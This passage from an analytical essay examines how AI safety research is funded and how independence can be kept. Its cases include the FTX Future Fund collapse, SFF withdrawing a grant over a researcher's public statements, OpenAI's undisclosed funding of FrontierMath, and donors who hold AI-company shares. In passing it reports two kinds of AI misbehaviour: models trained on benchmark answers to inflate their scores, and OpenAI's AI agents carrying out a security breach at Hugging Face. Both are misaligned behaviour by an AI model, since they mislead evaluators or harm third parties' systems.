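| Future Fund | Yes, if the donor escaped the same crash | Yes, unless FTX's estate could claim them | No |
| MacArthur | Yes, but every grantee needed one at once | For a while | No |
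| Future of Humanity Institute | No | Little | Yes |
| Good Ventures | Yes, if the donor liked the subject | Yes, for areas it later reopened | No |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Yes | Yes, during the changeover | Perhaps, for the fund itself |

These five cases are weak evidence of how often funders leave, because they are known only through large losses or public arguments. People have little reason to write about a foundation that renews the same grants for 20 years. Within the five, organisations with websites and lawyers left far more evidence than individuals did. Lightcone's finances in 2023 are on record, but there seems to be no published account of what happened to the 119 people and projects with small Future Fund grants. Some would have left the field anyway, and some may have done useful work that no steadier donor would have paid for.

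The Future Fund published its grants, so someone could look up its recipients today and compare them with people who received similar grants from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Differences in how the two funders chose people would complicate the comparison. But the fund's collapse had nothing to do with the quality of anyone's research, so it is a better test of how losing funding affects careers than most grant refusals.

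A second donor helps partly by making savings last longer. An organisation that spends $1 million a year and has $500,000 in the bank can continue for six months if its only donor leaves. If it has two equal donors and one leaves, it is short of only $500,000 a year, so the same savings last a year. If it has four equal donors and one leaves, the savings last two years. An independent researcher can do the same with two half-time grants, but she has to write twice as many applications.

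The donors' wealth also has to come from different sources. Much of the new money that AI safety organisations expect will come from shareholders in AI companies. EA Funds cites an estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended giving across all causes. A sharp fall in the value of AI companies could therefore reduce the budgets of the OpenAI Foundation and many other donors at once, much as falling technology and cryptocurrency prices reduced donors' budgets in 2022.

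Choosing a host involves a harder trade-off. A university or an umbrella charity can employ people, handle tax and lend a new group its reputation. But it can stop a group from hiring, as Oxford did, and its other projects can cause trouble for the group. The FTX estate sued Lightcone's parent charity along with Lightcone. After settling with the estate, Effective Ventures planned to turn its projects into separate organisations. A small group may be wise to start under a host if the two first agree in writing how the group could leave and whether it could take its staff, grants and name.

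Donors can protect people too, and protecting an individual costs little. Six months of final support for a researcher who lives on $60,000 a year costs $30,000. MacArthur's last grants gave organisations similar support, and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute did the same for its scientists. A donor could promise such a payment at the start of a grant, so that the grantee knows how long she would have to find other work. If the donor went bankrupt, as FTX did, the promise would be worthless unless someone else already held the money, and even then the bankruptcy estate might try to reclaim it.

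## Cases where money touched what researchers could say

None of those donors publicly blamed their withdrawal on something a grantee had said. Two other disputes linked funding more directly to speech. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) withdrew a grant because of a researcher's public statements, and in 2024 a contract with OpenAI kept a research organisation from telling its contributors who was paying for their work.

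### Advocacy and public statements at SFF

An application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can fail even if the evaluators support it. A separate organisation, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), runs the rounds and helps to carry out the grants. According to SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC takes responsibility for the effects of those grants and can decline to facilitate one, most likely because it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefits.

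During the 2026 round the fund tested new eligibility rules. Zach, the evaluator who wrote *SFF is very suboptimal*, called them confusing and said that some were meant to avoid funding a large share of "advocacy" projects. He thought the rules wasted evaluators' time, left several groups unsure whether they were eligible and could lead the fund to miss good grants. Ethan Ashkie, SFC's chief executive, answered many of Zach's other complaints in detail but not this one.

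Another evaluator from the round wrote that SFF had suggested he wait to write publicly about his biggest concern until it had a final policy in September, and that he had agreed. He didn't name the concern, so it may have had nothing to do with advocacy, and criticism of a draft policy can go out of date quickly. One reader told Zach that his post had damaged SFF's reputation and that a private note might have been better. Another took the post as a point in SFF's favour, because he couldn't recall a grantmaker at any other foundation publicly explaining why the foundation was doing a poor job.

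The Survival and Flourishing Fund had no general objection to advocacy. Its 2026 call invited policy advocacy on climate change and legislative advocacy for animals, and Jaan Tallinn's priorities include liability laws and compulsory labels for AI, which require persuading legislators. The fund's objection seems to have been to how people argue about AI. Manifund reports that SFC does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse".

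SFC's refusal to fund people who call for violence limits conduct but leaves researchers free to report any finding, and almost any employer would do the same. Its clause about inflaming public discourse can affect research too. If a grantee obtained documents showing that an AI company hid a dangerous failure, an accurate report would foreseeably make people angry, and a careful forecast that puts the chance of human extinction at 50% might too. SFC may have meant only insults and scare campaigns, but applicants can't tell where the line is, and the easiest way to stay clear of it is to choose a duller question or write a milder conclusion. If SFC published anonymised refusals with its reasons, outsiders could check whether it judges tone rather than opinion.

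In 2026, SFC also invited other organisations to advise on 30 to 35 proposed grants. It chose groups that it trusted and had recommended for funding or worked with before. They could give a positive or negative opinion on each grant, or abstain. Nine groups took part, and four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation.

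SFC first told evaluators and Speculators that this panel voted on grants and could approve or veto them. It now says this was a miscommunication caused by internal confusion about the panel's role, and Ashkie has taken responsibility for it. SFC now says the opinions were never binding and were only one input to its own decisions. But it typically shows evaluators how many opinions were positive and negative, so someone who believed the panel had a veto could reasonably have given up on a project that several groups disliked.

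The panel's confidentiality protects its members from applicants but not from donors. SFC's staff and the donors can see which organisation gave which opinion, so a member that hopes for money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) next year might hesitate to call a donor's favourite project harmful. Five of the nine members are anonymous, so an applicant who has criticised another group's work can't know whether that group is now judging hers. Anonymous peer review has the same weakness, but public funders usually require reviewers to declare conflicts of interest. SFF mentions no such requirement in its description of the panel.

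Asking for advice was sensible in itself, because SFC has only about ten staff and a group working on the same subject is more likely than SFC to know that a planned campaign would upset a delicate negotiation. SFC expects to consult the panel more often, and to decline more grants, if AI makes the world more chaotic, which is also when researchers would probably have more to criticise.

In an update on 9 September, Ashkie admitted that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The process had also led SFC not to facilitate some grants that evaluators had recommended. A shortage of money doesn't explain those refusals, since recommendations in the main round later totalled $63.13 million, more than twice the top of SFF's estimate.

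### The withdrawn recommendation

SFF announced the main round's results on 30 September. Three days later it publicly withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, the independent alignment researcher whose work it had supported in 2025. SFF said it had learned, after the announcement, of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth had already received an early Speculation Grant, but the funders would not pay the rest of the recommended amount. The round's total fell by about $1.4 million in the first half of October, but Manifund doesn't say how much of that had been recommended for Wentworth.

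Manifund's summary does not identify the statements or include a reply from Wentworth, so outsiders have one party's verdict and no evidence to judge it by. How much the withdrawal should worry other grantees depends on what the statements were.

SFF said it objected to something Wentworth had said in public, not to his research, which it had just recommended for more funding. The objection therefore limits conduct rather than research, but universities often protect this kind of conduct too. The American Association of University Professors has held since 1964 that a university should not dismiss academics for what they say as citizens unless it clearly shows they are unfit for their posts. Academics facing dismissal would also normally get a hearing before their colleagues. Donors don't promise grantees these protections, and grantees have no formal way to appeal.

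The timing of a withdrawal could also harm a career, whatever the reason for it. A researcher might turn down a job the day after hearing she has a grant, then lose the grant two days later. SFF warns on its results page that some recommendations may change later, so she would be wise to wait for the money before turning down the job. SFF pays independent researchers only through an existing charity, so they also need one that is willing to be associated with what they say.

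The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) cannot recommend grants to organisations in countries that the US government has declared foreign adversaries. This eligibility rule applies regardless of what researchers say, so it could exclude good research on nuclear war or AI governance.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI released it in November 2024, after commissioning problems from more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch kept most of the problems private, because a model trained on the answers can score well without being able to do the mathematics. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of the problems.

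On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark developed by Epoch AI. Around the same time, Epoch revised its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support, which the first version had not mentioned. In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many contributors had not known about this support. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly to the benchmark told her they had not known OpenAI would have exclusive access to it. Most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

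Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he thought Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch had told some contributors that an AI company was providing money, but it did not do so systematically or name the company. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, but Besiroglu said it had agreed orally not to train its models on them.

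Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch would withhold the solutions to about 50 so that it could test OpenAI's models on problems whose answers the company had not seen. It also promised to tell future contributors from the start who was paying and who would have access.

The withheld problems can reveal a large unfair advantage but not a small one. If a model solves 25% of the problems OpenAI has seen, it should solve 12 or 13 of 50 similar problems that OpenAI hasn't seen, give or take about three. A score of 5 would therefore look suspicious, but 10 could easily be bad luck.

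When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on them. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI may have used more computing power or a better set-up, and that the two tests used different selections of problems. The public version of o3 also differed from the one OpenAI tested in December.

There is no sign that OpenAI changed any of Epoch's findings, but the secrecy clause in its contract affected whether mathematicians could make an informed choice about whom to work for and whether readers could judge o3's score when it came out. Epoch already had substantial support from Open Philanthropy when it accepted the clause, so having another funder was not enough to prevent this. Funders can also use their terms to protect openness. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires grantees by default to release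 their results and software openly, with exceptions for cases such as security hardware that openness might weaken.

### Money from AI companies and their shareholders

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath directly, but a growing share of company wealth reaches researchers through foundations, employees and investors. The OpenAI Foundation is the largest example. Its AI resilience programme, run by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The conduct of AI companies is not among these areas, though work on model safety might touch on it.

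The sharpest public criticism has been that the foundation gives too little. The blog post *AI 161 Part 2*, from spring 2026, puts the foundation's worth at over $100 billion and its planned giving for the year at less than 1% of that, mostly for causes unrelated to the dangers of very advanced AI. It calls the offer "mostly nothing". The post also quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who was more favourable because she had never expected the foundation to fund any safety research.

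By late September, the foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report cited by Manifund. If the foundation's stake in OpenAI is worth $100 billion, a 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the foundation about $1 billion, roughly what it planned to give in a year. It therefore has a much larger financial interest in OpenAI's reputation than in the success of any grant. This interest is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that the foundation has influenced anyone's conclusions.

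The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research in 2023. An independent body, the Meridian Institute, administered it at first. An outside administrator can make it easier for grantees to publish bad news about the companies. The arrangement ended after less than two years for reasons unrelated to independence. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the forum has managed the fund directly since then. The fund announced its latest grantees in December 2025 and now appears to be winding down.

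Companies also give researchers non-cash support. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia committed computing power it valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The training-data company Mercor announced a $5 million safety fund in September that also covers the time of experts on its platform. Small companies can apply unless they sell training data. Such support may be harder to replace than money, because a researcher who has built a project around one supplier's equipment or experts would have to redesign it if that support ended.

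The largest new source of funding could be people who own shares in AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all the company's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and Anthropic had promised to match them. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimates the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two companies' stock-market listings. That is more than 20 times the 2026 total for all the funders on Manifund's list, although much of the new money may go to other causes.

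Some of the field's established donors also owe their wealth to AI companies. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, Shapira (2026), who was an SFF evaluator that year, calls Tallinn one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Much of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune comes from Meta, which also develops AI models. Tallinn and Moskovitz funded all of SFF's 2026 main round and are among the main donors to Lightcone Commons. A researcher who refused all money connected to AI companies would therefore rule out most philanthropic funding for AI safety, including nearly everything from Coefficient.

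### Dependence without interference

There is a case against taking such money even if the donor never interferes. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere in her life at will, even if he never uses it. A servant with an indulgent master, for example, still has to keep him in a good mood. On this view, a non-profit that could not survive without one AI company's money lacks independence, however generous the company is.

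Whether that non-profit also criticises the company less is a separate question that evidence could answer. It may become unable to criticise the company while it is still willing to, even if nobody at the company asks it to keep quiet. Suppose it grows from 10 people to 40 on company money. It would then have to find 30 salaries elsewhere before it could risk offending its donor. It would probably also have hired people who were comfortable with the arrangement and started projects that need the company's cooperation. If it then discovered something damaging to the company, it might have no other large donor to turn to.

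Donations of shares also tie a group's income to the value of the company that issued them. For example, a policy group might receive a fixed number of an AI company's shares each year, worth $2 million at current prices. If the group campaigns successfully for a law that halves the company's value, it also halves its income from the shares. Even a donor who sincerely supports the law can remove this conflict only by selling the shares first and donating the cash.

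Others think that refusing the money would do more harm. Shapira encouraged applicants to "take some of Anthropic's money and use it for good". This view could be right if, for example, a safety group that took company money found ten serious flaws in AI systems each year and kept quiet about one, while a group that refused the money could afford only half as many staff and published all five flaws it found. The public would learn about nine flaws from the first group and five from the second.

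The comparison changes if the first group hides the worst flaw, which is the one the company would most want hidden. Readers who suspect an omission may also distrust the other nine. The example also depends on the second group being unable to find another donor, which was often true when the field was poor but is less plausible for a well-known group in 2026.

Company money probably does little harm to research on why an AI model ignores instructions, because the company and the public both benefit from the answer. Their interests conflict when someone investigates whether the company broke its own safety rules, or argues for a law that would slow it down. In 2026 Redwood Research investigated a security breach that OpenAI's AI agents had carried out at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Stan notes that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, so it didn't rely on OpenAI for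 most of its salaries.

Tallinn holds shares in Anthropic, but his published priorities include speed limits on training AI models, liability laws and global off-switches, all of which could reduce the company's value. His case suggests that a financial interest is a poor guide to what a particular donor will support, though his grants may still favour some critics over others.

### What the safeguards block

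Funders and researchers have tried several ways of protecting independence, and each one blocks a different kind of pressure.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing company money (Astralis) | Pressure from AI companies and their staff | Pressure from other donors, including investors |
| Giving away equity (Coefficient Giving) | Profit from the companies it invests in | Wealth from older holdings |
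| Refusing payment for evaluations (METR) | Losing income over an unwelcome result | Losing access to the models |
| Several funders at once (FAR.AI) | Ruin when one funder leaves | Funders who consult one another |
| Pooled funds with independent evaluators | One donor choosing every grant | Donors' choice of evaluators, and refusals by the organiser |
| Matching pledges | Reliance on the pledging donor alone | Reliance on whoever gives the matched money |
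| Disclosure | Hidden influence | Influence that readers can see but not measure |

The Astralis Foundation has one of the strictest donor rules. It takes no money from major AI companies, their employees, governments or political parties active in AI policy, and it says none of its more than a dozen donors dominates. Manifund's description of the rule does not mention investors, so a large shareholder in an AI company who has never worked for one could presumably still give. By August 2026 Astralis had mobilised more than $60 million for the year and aimed to reach about $100 million by December, so the rule has not stopped it from growing. The rule will be harder to keep if AI employees become the field's main donors and other people give less because they assume the problem is solved.

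In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that, by default, it and Good Ventures will keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They will give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that their funding for AI policy stays independent of any financial interest in companies the policy would affect. The charity reports that Coefficient expects to have invested hundreds of millions of dollars in such companies by the end of 2027, though the shares' eventual value is uncertain.

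The policy removes the most direct reason to protect a company, which is owning its shares, but a much weaker one remains. Coefficient wants the malaria charity to have money, and if the shares do well, Coefficient can spend more of its own cash on something else. The policy also doesn't change where Moskovitz's existing wealth came from, and it is too new for anyone to know whether Coefficient would treat a critic of one of these companies differently.

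METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI had shared sensitive information under a confidentiality agreement, and that the company's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. OpenAI had no fee to withhold, but it could still control METR's access and had a say over publication. Because METR disclosed the arrangement, readers could take it into account when judging the report. A law that gave evaluators a right of access would address this problem better than any rule about payment.

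FAR.AI, a technical research non-profit, has received money from both the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Open Philanthropy. Having two funders gives it more room to disagree with either, especially if they don't consult each other. But funders share information. SFF reserves the right to show applications to other funders that might be interested, which can bring an applicant more money but also makes the second funder's opinion less independent of the first's. FAR.AI also sits on SFC's advisory panel, so it advises a funder on other groups' grants while depending on such funders.

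Pooled funds with independent evaluators have had the clearest public test. In 2026 SFC declined to facilitate some of the grants that SFF's evaluators had recommended, and SFF withdrew another after announcing it. Because the evaluators were independent, applicants could be recommended even if they were unpopular with most of the panel, but the organiser or the donors could still block their grants.

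Lightcone Commons may run into the same difficulty because, as *Closing the LTFF* explains, its donors also choose which evaluators to back. The platform's standard fee includes 2% for evaluators, or about $900,000 on a $45 million round if no donor gets a discount. Paying evaluators should improve their work, but it also gives them a reason to keep donors happy. Lightcone Commons could strengthen its evaluators' position by publishing, before a round begins, the grounds on which it or a donor may refuse a recommended grant.

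The independence a matching pledge gives a grantee depends on who the other donors are. Suppose SFF pledges up to $600,000, two dollars for each outside dollar, and one Anthropic employee gives the $300,000 needed to claim it all. If she would withhold her money over a critical report, the group stands to lose $900,000, so the pledge has tripled her influence. Several small donors would spread that risk. SFF has not published a study of whether pledges brought in new donors or changed how freely grantees spoke.

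Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt, but with FrontierMath it came late. Contributors could not object until they knew who was paying. Within a few weeks of their finding out, Epoch had apologised, explained who had access to the problems and promised clearer terms. Disclosure worked because the contributors had other jobs and could complain without losing their income. It would do less for a researcher who knows who pays her but can't afford to lose the grant.
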